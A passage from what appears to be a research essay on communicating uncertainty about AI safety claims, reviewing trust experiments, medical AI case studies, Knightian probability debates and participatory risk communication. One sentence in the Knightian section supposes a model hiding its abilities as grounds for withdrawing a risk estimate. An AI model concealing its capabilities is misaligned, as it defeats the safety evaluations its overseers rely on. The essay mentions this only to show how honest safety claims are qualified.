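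| | No uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in its source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range did not significantly change trust in the number or its source. The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the source by about a third of a point. It indicated that the number was uncertain but not by how much, and a reader who can't tell whether a number is off by 1% or 50% has some reason to distrust it. Probability words such as "unlikely" pose a different problem, because different readers take them to mean different things.

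The later experiments gave mostly similar results. Adding only "estimated" or "around" had no effect, because readers did not take these words as signs of uncertainty. The fourth experiment used figures on migration from the EU, with a sample that matched the UK population on age, gender and region. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but the two groups reacted to the uncertainty in the same way. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, while the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range's effect on trust in the source was close to zero. Admitting uncertainty never significantly increased trust.

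In October 2019 the researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website. The 1,531 people in the final sample saw an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. The participants were volunteers, about three quarters were men and most had a degree, so they were not typical of the public. They also already had a high opinion of the statisticians, at more than 5 out of 7.

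The second online experiment tested whether the size of the uncertainty mattered. For some of its 877 participants, the researchers halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, or changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of these changes significantly affected how uncertain the figure seemed. Participants trusted the figure slightly more with the smallest uncertainty than with the original, but not significantly less with the largest. The researchers think participants may have lacked the context to tell whether a range was wide or narrow.

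That explanation is plausible, and it makes the main result less reassuring. The widest range was four times as wide as the narrowest, so people's trust should have differed between them if it reflected the evidence. If people react to the presence of a range and not to its width, a developer can admit to enormous uncertainty with almost no loss of trust, and listeners will be no better informed. The developer could help by explaining what the range means for the decision. For example, telling a hospital that "even at the bottom of this range, the system would catch more unready patients than your present checks" would let it compare the range with what it does now.

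Kerr and colleagues found much the same in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They told 10,519 people in twelve countries that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered ratings of the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on ratings of the source. The vague verbal statement lowered ratings of the number by 0.26 points and ratings of the source by 0.12. In a second study, 2,309 people in the UK read about daily deaths, either in the past week or forecast for the next. Adding a range did not significantly change trust in either case, even though the range for the forecast of 591 deaths a day was 371 to 1,081.

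### Studies that found a cost

However, a 2020 experiment by Kreps and Kriner, described by Kerr and colleagues, found that people shown a range for forecast COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people shown a single number. Kerr and colleagues asked about trust in the people responsible for one figure, while Kreps and Kriner asked about trust in scientists in general, which may explain part of the difference in results.

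*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (2025) reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States on whether wearing glasses protects people against COVID-19. In Norway, a margin of error combined with a plain-language description made the information seem less trustworthy. In the United States, the drop in perceived trustworthiness was much smaller and not statistically significant. Participants who learned of the uncertainty were also less inclined to wear glasses. This is a sensible response to weak evidence, though it looks like a drawback if the aim is to get people to wear them.

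Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, conclude from earlier research that margins of error usually have neutral or positive effects on credibility, while disagreement among experts often reduces trust. In their 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues describe an experiment in which college students reading news found scientists more trustworthy when the scientists themselves disclosed the limits of their work. When other researchers repeated the study with people in shopping malls, the journalists gained credibility but the scientists did not, according to Gretton and Mastroianni.

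*Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, a study of personalised nutrition, cites interview research suggesting that where trust is already low, people may take an admission of uncertainty to mean that nobody is accountable. It also cites evidence that people mistrust claims of absolute safety even more. A distrusted company may therefore have no statement that people will like, but it still has reason to avoid claiming absolute safety.

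Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, whereas safety claims have to last for months or years. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, had people read either a certain or an openly uncertain government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine, then told them that the vaccine worked less well than the announcement had suggested. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among those who had read the uncertain version. That version contained a range, an explanation and some cautious wording, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them helped.

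A developer faces the same situation whenever it revises a failure rate. Customers will reasonably feel misled if it announces "2%" and later has to change that to 4%. If it had first announced "about 2%, and probably between 1% and 5%", the new figure would be within the range it gave them.

### A company describing its own product

None of these experiments involved a company describing the safety of its own AI system, and the results may not carry over to that case. Statisticians who publish an unemployment figure aren't selling anything, so readers have little reason to wonder why they include a margin of error. When a company admits that its product might fail, one customer may think it honest for risking a sale, while another may assume the admission is there for legal protection.

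People also find it harder to doubt a claim about a product's safety without doubting its source, because the uncertainty reflects on those who built the product and decided to sell it. They can attribute uncertainty about the number of tigers in India to the difficulty of counting them.

The ranges in these experiments expressed direct uncertainty about a number, but much of the doubt about AI safety is indirect, such as doubt about whether the tests resembled real use. Van der Bles and colleagues leave the effects of indirect uncertainty to future research. A developer with no defensible range may say only that "some risk remains", which resembles the vague statement that reduced trust the most in the experiments. The developer would do better to explain what evidence is missing.

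Lastly, the participants had little at stake in the number of tigers. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that they did not study personal health outcomes, where people might react more strongly to uncertainty.

Two medical studies are closer to the commercial case, but their results differ. Gretton and Mastroianni describe one of them, a 2012 experiment by Longman and colleagues on the side effects of an acne medicine. Presenting the risk as a range made the messenger less credible than presenting a single figure. When the range was fairly narrow, a drug company still lost credibility but a local clinician did not.

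*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024) describes an experiment that asked 1,777 people in the UK to imagine they had kidney cancer and had to choose between monitoring it and having part of the kidney removed. Each participant saw predictions from an online tool, with the logo of Cambridge University, the National Health Service or the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, or with no logo. Some also read that the true benefits might be higher or lower than shown. Others read that the estimates were "less well tested for people with the characteristics you have selected". Neither caveat had a measurable effect on trust in the tool, whichever logo appeared, or on whether people changed their choice of treatment.

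This result may reassure companies that are nervous about admitting uncertainty, but it is less encouraging for patients. Patients have a reason to trust a tool's prediction less if the tool is less well tested for people like them, yet participants who were told this trusted the prediction as much as those who were not. They saw the page only once and the illness was imaginary, so real patients might pay closer attention. Still, this caveat is the most like an honest statement about the safety of an AI system, and participants seem to have given it little weight.

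### Five introductions to a skin-cancer system

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether an honest introduction to an AI system helps ordinary people judge it. They recruited 418 UK adults, chosen to reflect the population by sex, age and region, and showed each the system's results for 15 skin lesions. Each result included a photograph, a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

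Before they began, everyone learned in simple terms how accurate the system was overall. The rest of the introduction came in five versions.

| Group | What the introduction added |
|---|---|
| Low information | No examples |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction |

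For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction and its trustworthiness, and estimated its accuracy. To encourage careful estimates, the researchers offered a bonus to the tenth of participants whose accuracy estimates were best. They gave participants different sets of 15 lesions, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. They could then measure calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance.

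Demonstrating the system's weaknesses did not reduce people's trust in its predictions. On a scale of 0 to 100, average trust was about 73 in the limitations group, which saw the demonstration, and 67 in the low-information group. This difference does not show that admitting faults raises trust, because the limitations group had also seen examples and the low-information group had not. The full-disclosure group is a fairer comparison because it saw the same kinds of example without the demonstration, and its trust did not differ significantly from the limitations group's.

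The effect on calibration was small and inconsistent. Ventura and colleagues compared ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The limitations and low-information groups differed significantly on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the two groups no longer differed after adjusting for how trusting people were at the start. Whether the examples were flattering or unflattering made no difference.

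The sets of lesions people saw explained 31% to 33% of the variation in how well case-by-case ratings matched performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed how good the predictions were.

Some of that gap probably comes from how calibration is calculated. If everybody rated every prediction at 70, whatever they saw, people whose set contained 11 correct predictions out of 15 (73%) would look well calibrated, and people whose set contained eight (53%) would look badly calibrated. The set of lesions would explain much of the variation in calibration even though it had no effect on trust. The general questionnaire shows signs of this, since the sets explained only 0.2% of the variation in people's trust but about 12% of the variation in how well that trust matched performance. The sets explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case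 trust ratings, so what people see probably does affect their trust, but less than the larger figures suggest.

Calibration did not visibly improve over fifteen cases of practice. Trust fell very slightly, but that trend disappeared once the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers could not reliably estimate how calibration changed from case to case, so participants may have learned a little without the study detecting it. But participants had almost nothing to learn from, because only the researchers knew which lesions were melanomas. A hospital can give better feedback by telling clinicians, after a day or two, which patients needed the tube put back.

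The participants also hardly distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Their ratings of the three rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 (the maximum is 1). The distinctions at the start of this section are useful to researchers, but when members of the public fill in a questionnaire based on them, their answers may reflect one general impression measured three times.

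### Confidence shown with single outputs

More experiments have studied uncertainty about a single output than uncertainty about a whole system. The single-output experiments are indirect evidence about safety claims, but they show how people react when a machine reports uncertainty.

In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 26 people in a virtual street at night and had a driverless car approach. In some trials, a screen on the car showed its confidence as 90% or 20%. In others, the car signalled high or low confidence by how unevenly it braked. People trusted the car more when it signalled high confidence, and they preferred the screen to the uneven braking, which some found dangerous.

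Every version of the car signalled its confidence in some way, so the experiment can't show whether doing so gains or loses trust compared with showing nothing. The car also stopped every time, which made the 20% car as safe as the 90% car, so people who trusted it less were responding only to the number. Four participants thought the percentage was the battery level. In interviews, 12 said they would trust a car more if it communicated uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less.

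Chatbots express doubt in words, and controlled studies have established that these hedges can change how much people rely on an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews one such study, a 2024 experiment in which Kim and colleagues studied people looking up medical information with an AI search engine. Some of the search engine's wrong answers included hedges, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure", or in impersonal wording.

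Showing uncertainty can change people's reliance on AI for the worse. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty marks on individual words, on the relations an answer asserts, and on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Marking relations led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Marks on relations or on the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. A company that added any of these marks could truthfully claim to disclose uncertainty, but it would have to observe how users responded to know whether the marks had helped.

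Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined behaviour outside the laboratory. They collected 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared or agreed to release. About three quarters of the pairs contained a checkable claim and a relevant reply. In 29% of those, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on as if the answer were right.

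Users were slightly more likely to question hedged answers than unhedged ones. The ratio of users who checked an answer to users who simply carried on was 1.10 times as high for hedged answers, and the same ratio for challenging an answer was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 100 users check an unhedged answer for every 700 who carry on, about 110 would check a hedged answer for every 700 who carry on. When users wanted technical help, they checked hedged answers more often than unhedged ones but openly disagreed with them less often.

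These are associations, and the hedges may not have caused them. Chatbots probably hedge more on difficult questions, which users would check more often anyway. The researchers also used an AI model to sort the replies, and they couldn't see what users looked up elsewhere. A user who silently checked a hedged answer and found it correct would count as having accepted it. The data record only what people typed next, not whether they privately trusted the answer. Even so, if hedges had a large effect on how people question chatbots, several hundred thousand replies would probably have shown a stronger association.

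Users may check so little because checking is hard. Biswas and Lin found that 32% of answers referred to research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The released records may have lost some links, but a user who wanted to check a hedged answer often had no link to follow.

### Telling people where a system fails

General warnings do no better than hedges. Blanchard and colleagues separate three steps that other studies often treat as one: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and deciding whether to act on it. In one experiment they review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how often medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice, though it should at least arouse suspicion. Like other blanket warnings, the notice doesn't identify which diagnoses are doubtful.

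More specific information looks more promising, although few studies have tested it. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. In three kinds of task, those people became better at catching the system's errors and at relying on it only when it was right. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations could make people rely more on the system whether it was right or wrong.

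Ventura and colleagues' limitations group also learned about a specific weakness, but this helped them little, perhaps partly because they couldn't use the information. They knew that blurring a photograph could change the prediction, but they couldn't retake the photograph or run the system again. By contrast, a clinician who knows that the extubation system doesn't measure coughing can check the patient's cough before acting on a "ready" prediction.

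## Relevance: listeners with different knowledge and standards of proof

Knowing that the extubation system doesn't measure coughing is useful to a clinician but not to the patient's daughter, who can't do anything about it. Under Grice's maxim of relation, speakers should be relevant, and what is relevant depends on the listener.

Listeners know different technical terms. A nurse may not know what a neural network is, and a programmer may never have heard of extubation. Listeners also differ in what would change their decision, since a regulator can restrict an AI system to certain hospitals, while a patient can only accept or object to a treatment plan. They also accept different evidence. A programmer may be content with a good score on stored records, while a doctor may want a trial on patients. One patient interviewed for *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences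 of artificial intelligence* wanted to hear that the technology worked and "had been certified".

Simpler language removes differences in vocabulary but not in standards of proof. If a developer replaces "AUC-ROC" with "accuracy score", a doctor who wanted a clinical trial can understand the sentence but still lacks the evidence they wanted. People who ask for more evidence have not always misunderstood. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* argues that the evidence required depends on the risk and the intended use. A measuring aid whose results a pathologist reviews needs less evidence than a system that rules out a molecular test by itself.

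### What a score of 0.94 means

The developer in Kaas and Habli's example can convince a colleague that the extubation network is safe by citing its score of 0.94, because the colleague can supply the warrant, Toulmin's term for the reason that data support a claim. Toulmin thought the standards for judging an argument are "in practice field-dependent", so the colleague is following the habits of their field in accepting the score. But once somebody states the warrant for a clinician, it looks weak enough that the colleague should have asked for it too.

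The score means that if we randomly choose one hour when a patient was ready to have the tube removed and another when a patient was not, the network has a 94% chance of ranking the first higher. To argue from this score that the network is safe, the developer needs a warrant such as "a network that ranks patients this well will rarely recommend removing the tube too early."

Jia and colleagues' published results for the real network cast doubt on this warrant. The researchers also tested a random forest, which combines many simple decision rules. It scored only 0.77, but its reported precision was 90%, against 82% for the network, so a smaller share of its "ready" predictions were wrong. The forest found fewer of the ready hours, 77% against the network's 86%. A clinician whose main fear is removing a tube too early might still choose the forest despite its much lower score.

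The warrant also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists this among seven questions clinicians should ask about any AI tool. Jia and colleagues' network predicts whether a patient will still be intubated an hour later, and the test compared its predictions with what doctors at the Boston hospital did. If those doctors left a tube in a day longer than necessary, the network scored well by matching their decisions. Since the test also left out patients who had needed the tube back, 0.94 measures how closely the network reproduces the timing of successful extubations, not how patients fare when doctors follow its advice.

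*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 48-Hour Extubation Success in Mechanically Ventilated Children* (Sarı and Aliyeva, 2026) reports a higher score, 0.983, for a model that predicts whether a child will manage without the tube for 48 hours. That outcome is closer to what a parent wants to know, but the study included only 43 failures among 341 children, all at one centre. The two systems predict different outcomes, so a hospital could not tell which is better by comparing their scores.

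Clinicians seem to notice when a performance score doesn't show that a model suits their patient or question. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know whose records were in the training data and whose were not, so they could judge whether their own patient was similar. One said that a model scoring 0.88 is still not good if its balance between missed cases and false alarms is wrong for the question at hand.

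Mingels and colleagues also showed the participants three existing formats for describing a model. They liked the first page of "Model Facts" best, a short sheet designed for clinicians, but it left out the number of patients in the training data and the criteria for excluding people, which could change a decision. Those omissions don't depend on who was asked, but a study of eight volunteers from specialist hospitals can't show how common these preferences are.

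### One claim for four listeners

A good explanation varies the wording and amount of detail for different listeners but conveys the same uncertainty to all of them. For this network, the largest uncertainty is how often patients would need the tube put back in after the network predicts they are "ready".

| Listener | Version |
|---|---|
| Developer | "AUC 0.94, precision 82%, on 231 held-out admissions from one hospital. The labels are what the doctors did. We excluded failed extubations, so we can't estimate reintubation after a 'ready'." |
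| Clinician | "The system suggests when to start a breathing trial. On past records from one Boston hospital, 82 of every 100 'ready' predictions matched what the doctors did. We left out patients who had needed the tube back, so we don't know how often that would happen after a 'ready'. Examine the patient before you act." |
| Patient | "A computer program suggests when to test your breathing. On old records from one hospital, about 18 in every 100 of its 'ready' suggestions came when the doctors had kept the tube in. The researchers left out people who needed the tube back, so I can't tell you how often that would happen. I'll test your breathing before I decide." |
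| Regulator | "We seek approval only for prompting breathing trials. Our evidence is one test on stored records from one hospital: 231 admissions, precision 82%, recall 86%. From 8,860 admissions we excluded 1,521 without a successful discharge, 4,643 with missing or faulty data and 249 with a failed extubation, among others. We have no evidence on reintubation after a 'ready', and none from a second hospital." |

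The clinician's version drops the 0.94 because a clinician who sees a "ready" wants to know how often it is right. The regulator's version adds which patients were excluded from the test because a regulator can order another test that includes them. A real regulator would also want known contraindications and results for subgroups of patients, which *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends including in a performance report. This developer would have to admit that it had not compared error rates between groups.

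The clinician could also tell the patient how often tubes have to be put back in on their own ward. Rates vary too much for a general figure to be useful. *An Artificial Neural Network Model for Predicting Successful Extubation* reports failure in 5.1% of 3,602 planned extubations at one medical centre, while Jia and colleagues cite studies with rates of up to 25%. But the ward's figure describes the procedure as doctors carry it out now, so it can't replace the missing evidence about the system.

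### Probabilities for events without precedent

A hospital could remove much of the doubt about reintubation by counting cases, but nobody can count catastrophes that have never happened, and people disagree about whether it makes sense to give them probabilities. Ngo (2023), in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, blames this disagreement for many failed conversations about AI risk. "Knightian" refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where probabilities can be calculated, from uncertainty, where they can't.

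Some people report the probability that their model of the world implies. Others first adjust it for flaws in the model that they can't identify, which is what Ngo means by Knightian norms. After this adjustment, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens cooperating might put the chance of cooperation at 10% or even 30%.

In Ngo's sample dialogue, one person puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 90%. The other objects that nobody can forecast well enough to justify such a number. Both become frustrated, and they never discuss why the first person sees so few ways for humanity to survive.

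The reason to adjust is that people often fail to think of the right possibilities. Ngo imagines asking someone 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. That person could have considered every science they knew and still missed computer science, which didn't exist yet. Ngo suggests that the size of the adjustment should depend on the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions the person who holds it has made.

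Several people who commented on the essay defended giving direct numbers. Forecasters routinely put probabilities on questions that no formula can answer, and critics can attack each step of a twelve-step argument for a number. They can't do the same with "nobody can know" unless it comes with a reason, such as a physicist's explanation of why nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond a certain number of bounces. It is fair to ask for such a reason. But as another commenter pointed out, intuitive estimates become accurate through feedback, and there is no feedback on the probability of a unique catastrophe.

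One commenter observed that doubting a model makes a forecast less alarming only if one has some other reason to feel reassured. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly wrong, and that without the model one's best guess would be 5%. A pessimist whose model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe should then report

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5% = 81.5%

while a developer whose safety case implies a 0.1% chance should report

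0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.6%

The same doubt lowers the alarming figure by about a tenth and makes the reassuring one six times larger. People tend to raise the Knightian objection against predictions of doom, but here it counts more against a claim that the risk is tiny. The 5% is invented, and a best guess of one in a million without the model would hardly change the developer's figure. The two sides could therefore make progress by arguing about what the best guess without the model should be.

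Ngo advises speakers to use language that works for listeners on both sides. Where they can, they should describe their model ("I see very few plausible ways for us to survive") instead of announcing what will happen. When they make a claim about the world, they should choose words that would still be accurate with a larger or smaller adjustment. If they give a number, they should say whether it includes an adjustment. A commenter proposed also naming the circumstances in which the model would fail, which amounts to giving Toulmin's conditions of rebuttal. Another replied that the deepest doubts are about whether one's concepts fit the future at all, and that nobody can list those doubts in advance.

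A developer could combine these suggestions: "Our analysis gives a risk of 0.1%. That doesn't account for kinds of failure we haven't thought of. We would withdraw the figure if we found a model hiding its abilities." A listener who distrusts such numbers can still examine the analysis. Ngo thinks the unquantified part often makes little difference to what people should do, but this is less true of a regulator with a fixed limit. If the limit is 0.5%, a system would pass with an estimated risk of 0.1% but fail with one of 0.6%.

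### Situations with more than one legitimate reading

Some questions have no single right answer. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty from hermeneutic uncertainty, which arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways.

Delacroix and colleagues give the example of a patient who visits a doctor often, with vague and changing complaints that might be signs of domestic abuse. An AI system could produce a probability for each possible illness. The doctor must also decide whether to ask about abuse, when disclosure could put the patient in danger, and what to write in the record. They would have the system suggest that the doctor consider the patient's family circumstances and allow more time for the patient's own account.

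A percentage suits the question of whether the patient is being abused, because that is a matter of fact. If 30 of every 100 patients with this pattern of visits turned out to have been abused, a doctor would want to know that. Whether to record the suspicion is partly a value judgment, since careful doctors could agree on every fact and still weigh the patient's safety, privacy and wishes differently. More data therefore wouldn't make "It is 70% appropriate to record the suspicion" more accurate. The gentler suggestion still involves numbers, because something has to trigger it, and a hospital needs to know how often it appears and how many abused patients it misses.

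The problem also affects claims about the whole system. Suppose three experienced doctors review 100 of its suggestions. All three approve of 60 and all three object to 10. They split over the other 30, because some think a note in the record protects the patient and others fear that the abuser will read it. If two of the three approve in 20 of those cases, the developer can use a majority vote to report that "80% of suggestions were appropriate". A hospital would take this to mean that the system makes a mistake one time in five. It would learn more from the figures 60, 10 and 30, which include how often the doctors disagreed, and an account of what they disagreed about. It could then set its own policy on records.

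Delacroix and colleagues want professional communities to decide together how systems should express such doubts, and to keep revising what they decide. For the abuse case, they propose a group of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates. They concede that this takes time, whereas most organisations adopt AI to save time. Their paper is an argument and a research agenda, so we don't yet know whether the resulting wording would help doctors.

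### How American agencies express doubt

Regulators also have to communicate uncertainty, often to people who might help resolve it. In *Communication of Uncertainty in AI Regulations*, Phutane (2023) studied twelve documents about AI from US federal agencies: ten notices, one proposed rule and one final rule. Phutane found 42 passages that expressed uncertainty and sorted them into four types. Probabilistic uncertainty comes from chance and flawed data. Model uncertainty comes from the design of a system. Deep uncertainty exists when nobody knows how to measure or predict the consequences, and moral uncertainty exists when values are in question.

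The agencies mostly described uncertainty in words, whatever its type. They gave numbers only for model uncertainty, when comparing crashes of automated and human-driven cars. They often made an uncertainty concrete by asking about a particular situation. The patent office asked whether a company that trains an AI system should be able to own what the system invents. The road safety agency asked whether people in a car without driving controls would still need to see the warning lights.

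Agencies asked for opinions or solutions in 70% of the passages on probabilistic uncertainty and 57% of those on moral uncertainty. Their questions about data were specific, while those about values were broad. In two thirds of the passages on deep uncertainty, they only described the problem.

Asking a question is a good way to make uncertainty relevant, because readers learn which part of their own knowledge the agency lacks. However, the study is weak evidence that agencies generally do this. Requests for information are a common kind of notice, so the questions are unsurprising. The single proposed rule supplied 17 of the 42 passages, and "two thirds" of the passages on deep uncertainty might mean two out of three. Phutane did all the coding alone, and did not examine whether the public understood the questions or whether the agencies used the answers.

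### Objections to tailoring

A developer that prepares four versions of a claim may contradict itself. Kaas and Habli's developer seems to do this when it tells the clinician that the system ignores age and the regulator that age is an input. Even consistent versions can look evasive when listeners compare them. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing all the versions and the full record behind them. A clinician who reads the regulator's version should find more detail but nothing that contradicts what they were told. Participants in Mingels and colleagues' study wanted a similar arrangement, with a summary inside the software and further detail on demand.

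The United States may soon require less of this shared record. Federal certification rules make developers of health-record software supply a "model card" with details of any predictive tool. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the federal office for health information technology (ONC), would remove the requirement. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justifies the removal partly by saying that the cards have not been shown to be clinically useful. Even if busy clinicians get little from the cards, a hospital's own experts can still use them to check whether the short version is fair.

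Tailoring an explanation to the listener can also be condescending. Kaas and Habli's clinician gives a patient without technical training a confident answer and almost no evidence. Research with patients gives little support for assuming that they want so little information. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that two thirds of those surveyed thought it important to be told about every use of AI in their care. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, participants wanted to hear about a tool's limits, and one asked about its accuracy.

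Other patients want less. One man in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that he doesn't ask a plumber about tools either. Some patients interviewed for *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real-time artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* thought that any information should be short, since more might cause needless worry. These studies are small, but they show that patients differ in how much they want to know. A clinician can tell every patient the main doubt in a sentence or two and then ask whether they would like to hear more.

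The most serious objection is that caveats disappear as a claim passes from developer to clinician to patient. If a given caveat survives each of these two retellings 70% of the time, only about half of patients will hear it. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015) describes an experiment in which people passed messages about a risk along a chain. The messages gradually lost their content, while the sense of danger spread and grew. Bownds (2015), a blog post that reproduces a summary of the study, adds that each chain had ten people and that participants altered messages to fit their existing beliefs.

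A hospital's chain may lose less information because it has only two handovers and clinicians have training that the participants lacked. Still, the way participants altered messages suggests that developers may not be able to compensate for the loss by making the original message more cautious. A clinician who likes the system may drop the added caution, while one who distrusts the system may exaggerate it.

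Caveats may also never reach patients, because some clinicians see no need to mention the AI. Of the 18 radiologists interviewed for *From resistance to reliance*, five thought that patients need not hear about AI at all if a radiologist reviews the results. Where clinicians are willing to tell patients, the developer can supply a patient's version of the caveats with the system. The clinician can then hand the patient a page explaining that nobody has measured how often patients need the tube back after a "ready" prediction, rather than having to remember that caveat from a training session six months earlier.

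## Participation: affected people as sources of safety knowledge

Developers can inform patients with a page of caveats, but they learn nothing in return. If nurses use the extubation system in a way nobody planned, the developer will find out only if someone on the ward explains it.

### From numbers to partners

For a long time, specialists in risk communication concentrated on what experts should tell everyone else. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) quotes the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who in 1995 summed up the field's history as a series of beliefs, each beginning "All we have to do is". Communicators first thought they only had to get the numbers right, then that they had to tell people the numbers, and later that they had to explain them. When people still objected, communicators pointed out that the public had accepted similar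 risks before, then argued that the risk was a good deal, then tried being nice. The last belief in the series is "All we have to do is make them partners".

System cards and instructions for use still mostly give people numbers and explain them. Kaas and Habli's clinician reminds the patient that such procedures always carry risks, which is closer to pointing out that people have accepted similar risks before.

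According to the Institute of Medicine, communicators changed their approach when they realised that numbers and explanations alone would not lead people to accept decisions. Partnership can therefore be another way to win agreement. An older definition avoids this problem because it does not include agreement. In 1989 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, called risk communication "an interactive process of exchange of information and opinion" among individuals, groups and institutions. The exchange includes people's concerns and their reactions to the laws and institutions that manage the risk, so a patient who explains why they distrust the hospital's complaints office is taking part in it. The Council also advised against minimising uncertainty and wanted scientists to disclose their disagreements.

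The Institute of Medicine found that the US Environmental Protection Agency often put its analyses of uncertainty in appendices and did not always include the ranges in its summaries. The institute also cited earlier concerns that the agency had not involved affected people enough.

### The argument for listening

The case for two-way communication about AI safety can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

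1. Whether a system is safe depends on where and how people use it.
2. People who use the system, or whom it affects, know facts about this that its developer does not.
3. Some of those facts are defeaters, which undermine the safety claim.
4. So the developer needs to hear from these people as well as inform them.

Few people dispute that safety depends on context, and even companies that sell medical AI accept it. In February 2026, eight of them met the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises Britain's regulator of medical devices, and noted that the same system can carry different risks depending on a hospital's data, working routines and patients.

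People affected by an AI system know some facts about its safety but not others. A nurse knows whether colleagues read the system's alerts at three in the morning, but probably doesn't know its error rate on that ward, because nobody can work that out from a few memorable cases. Patients know whether they understood an explanation and whether they dared to object, but not whether the training data included people like them.

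One true report of an unplanned use can be enough to defeat a safety claim, because it shows that the tests missed something. But this is a reason to consult affected people only if the developer has no easier way to learn the same facts. The developer could study the system's logs or send someone to observe a hospital ward where the system is used, and sometimes that would work better than a meeting with them. However, logs can show that staff ignored an alert without showing why.

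The argument also leaves out that people can't recognise a defeater unless they know what the safety claim assumes. The developer therefore has to explain the assumptions and doubts behind the claim before it can expect useful reports.

### An unplanned use on the ward

Imagine a hospital that introduces the extubation system to prompt breathing trials, and where doctors also examine every patient on a ventilator each morning. In tests, the system recognised 86% of the hours in which patients were ready. The developer reasonably regards the other 14% as a minor problem, because the morning examination will catch most of those patients.

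Six months later the ward is short of staff, and doctors have begun to skip the morning examination for any patient the system hasn't marked as ready. If the system tends to miss the same patients hour after hour, about one ready patient in seven will now stay on the ventilator with nobody checking. The published figures are still correct, but they no longer support the claim that the system is acceptably safe in that hospital, because the tests never covered a ward where the absence of an alert replaces an examination.

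A nurse could report this in one sentence, but may not think it worth reporting, because the new routine saves time and the system seems reliable. The nurse has a reason to report it if the developer has told the ward, "Our safety claim depends on your examining every patient each morning, because the system misses some who are ready."

The nurse also needs to feel able to speak. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare held discussions with 117 people from 31 healthcare organisations. The participants warned that staff may trust AI too much when short of time, and that less experienced colleagues may be reluctant to challenge it. They also thought hospitals have limited ability to record incidents and near misses involving AI. The companies at the February meeting thought reports from clinicians were not enough and wanted automatic monitoring as well. In the imagined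 hospital, monitoring could show that examinations had become less frequent, and the nurse could explain why.

### Degrees of participation

People can take part in an AI project without having much effect on it. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a range of arrangements. At one end, a project consults people about their preferences. A project can go further by including people in discussions of options that someone else has drawn up, or by collaborating with them on new options. At the other end, participants own the process and decide how it works and what it produces. A scale from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which the paper cites, starts lower, with informing people.

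What people need to know about uncertainty depends on what the project is asking them to do.

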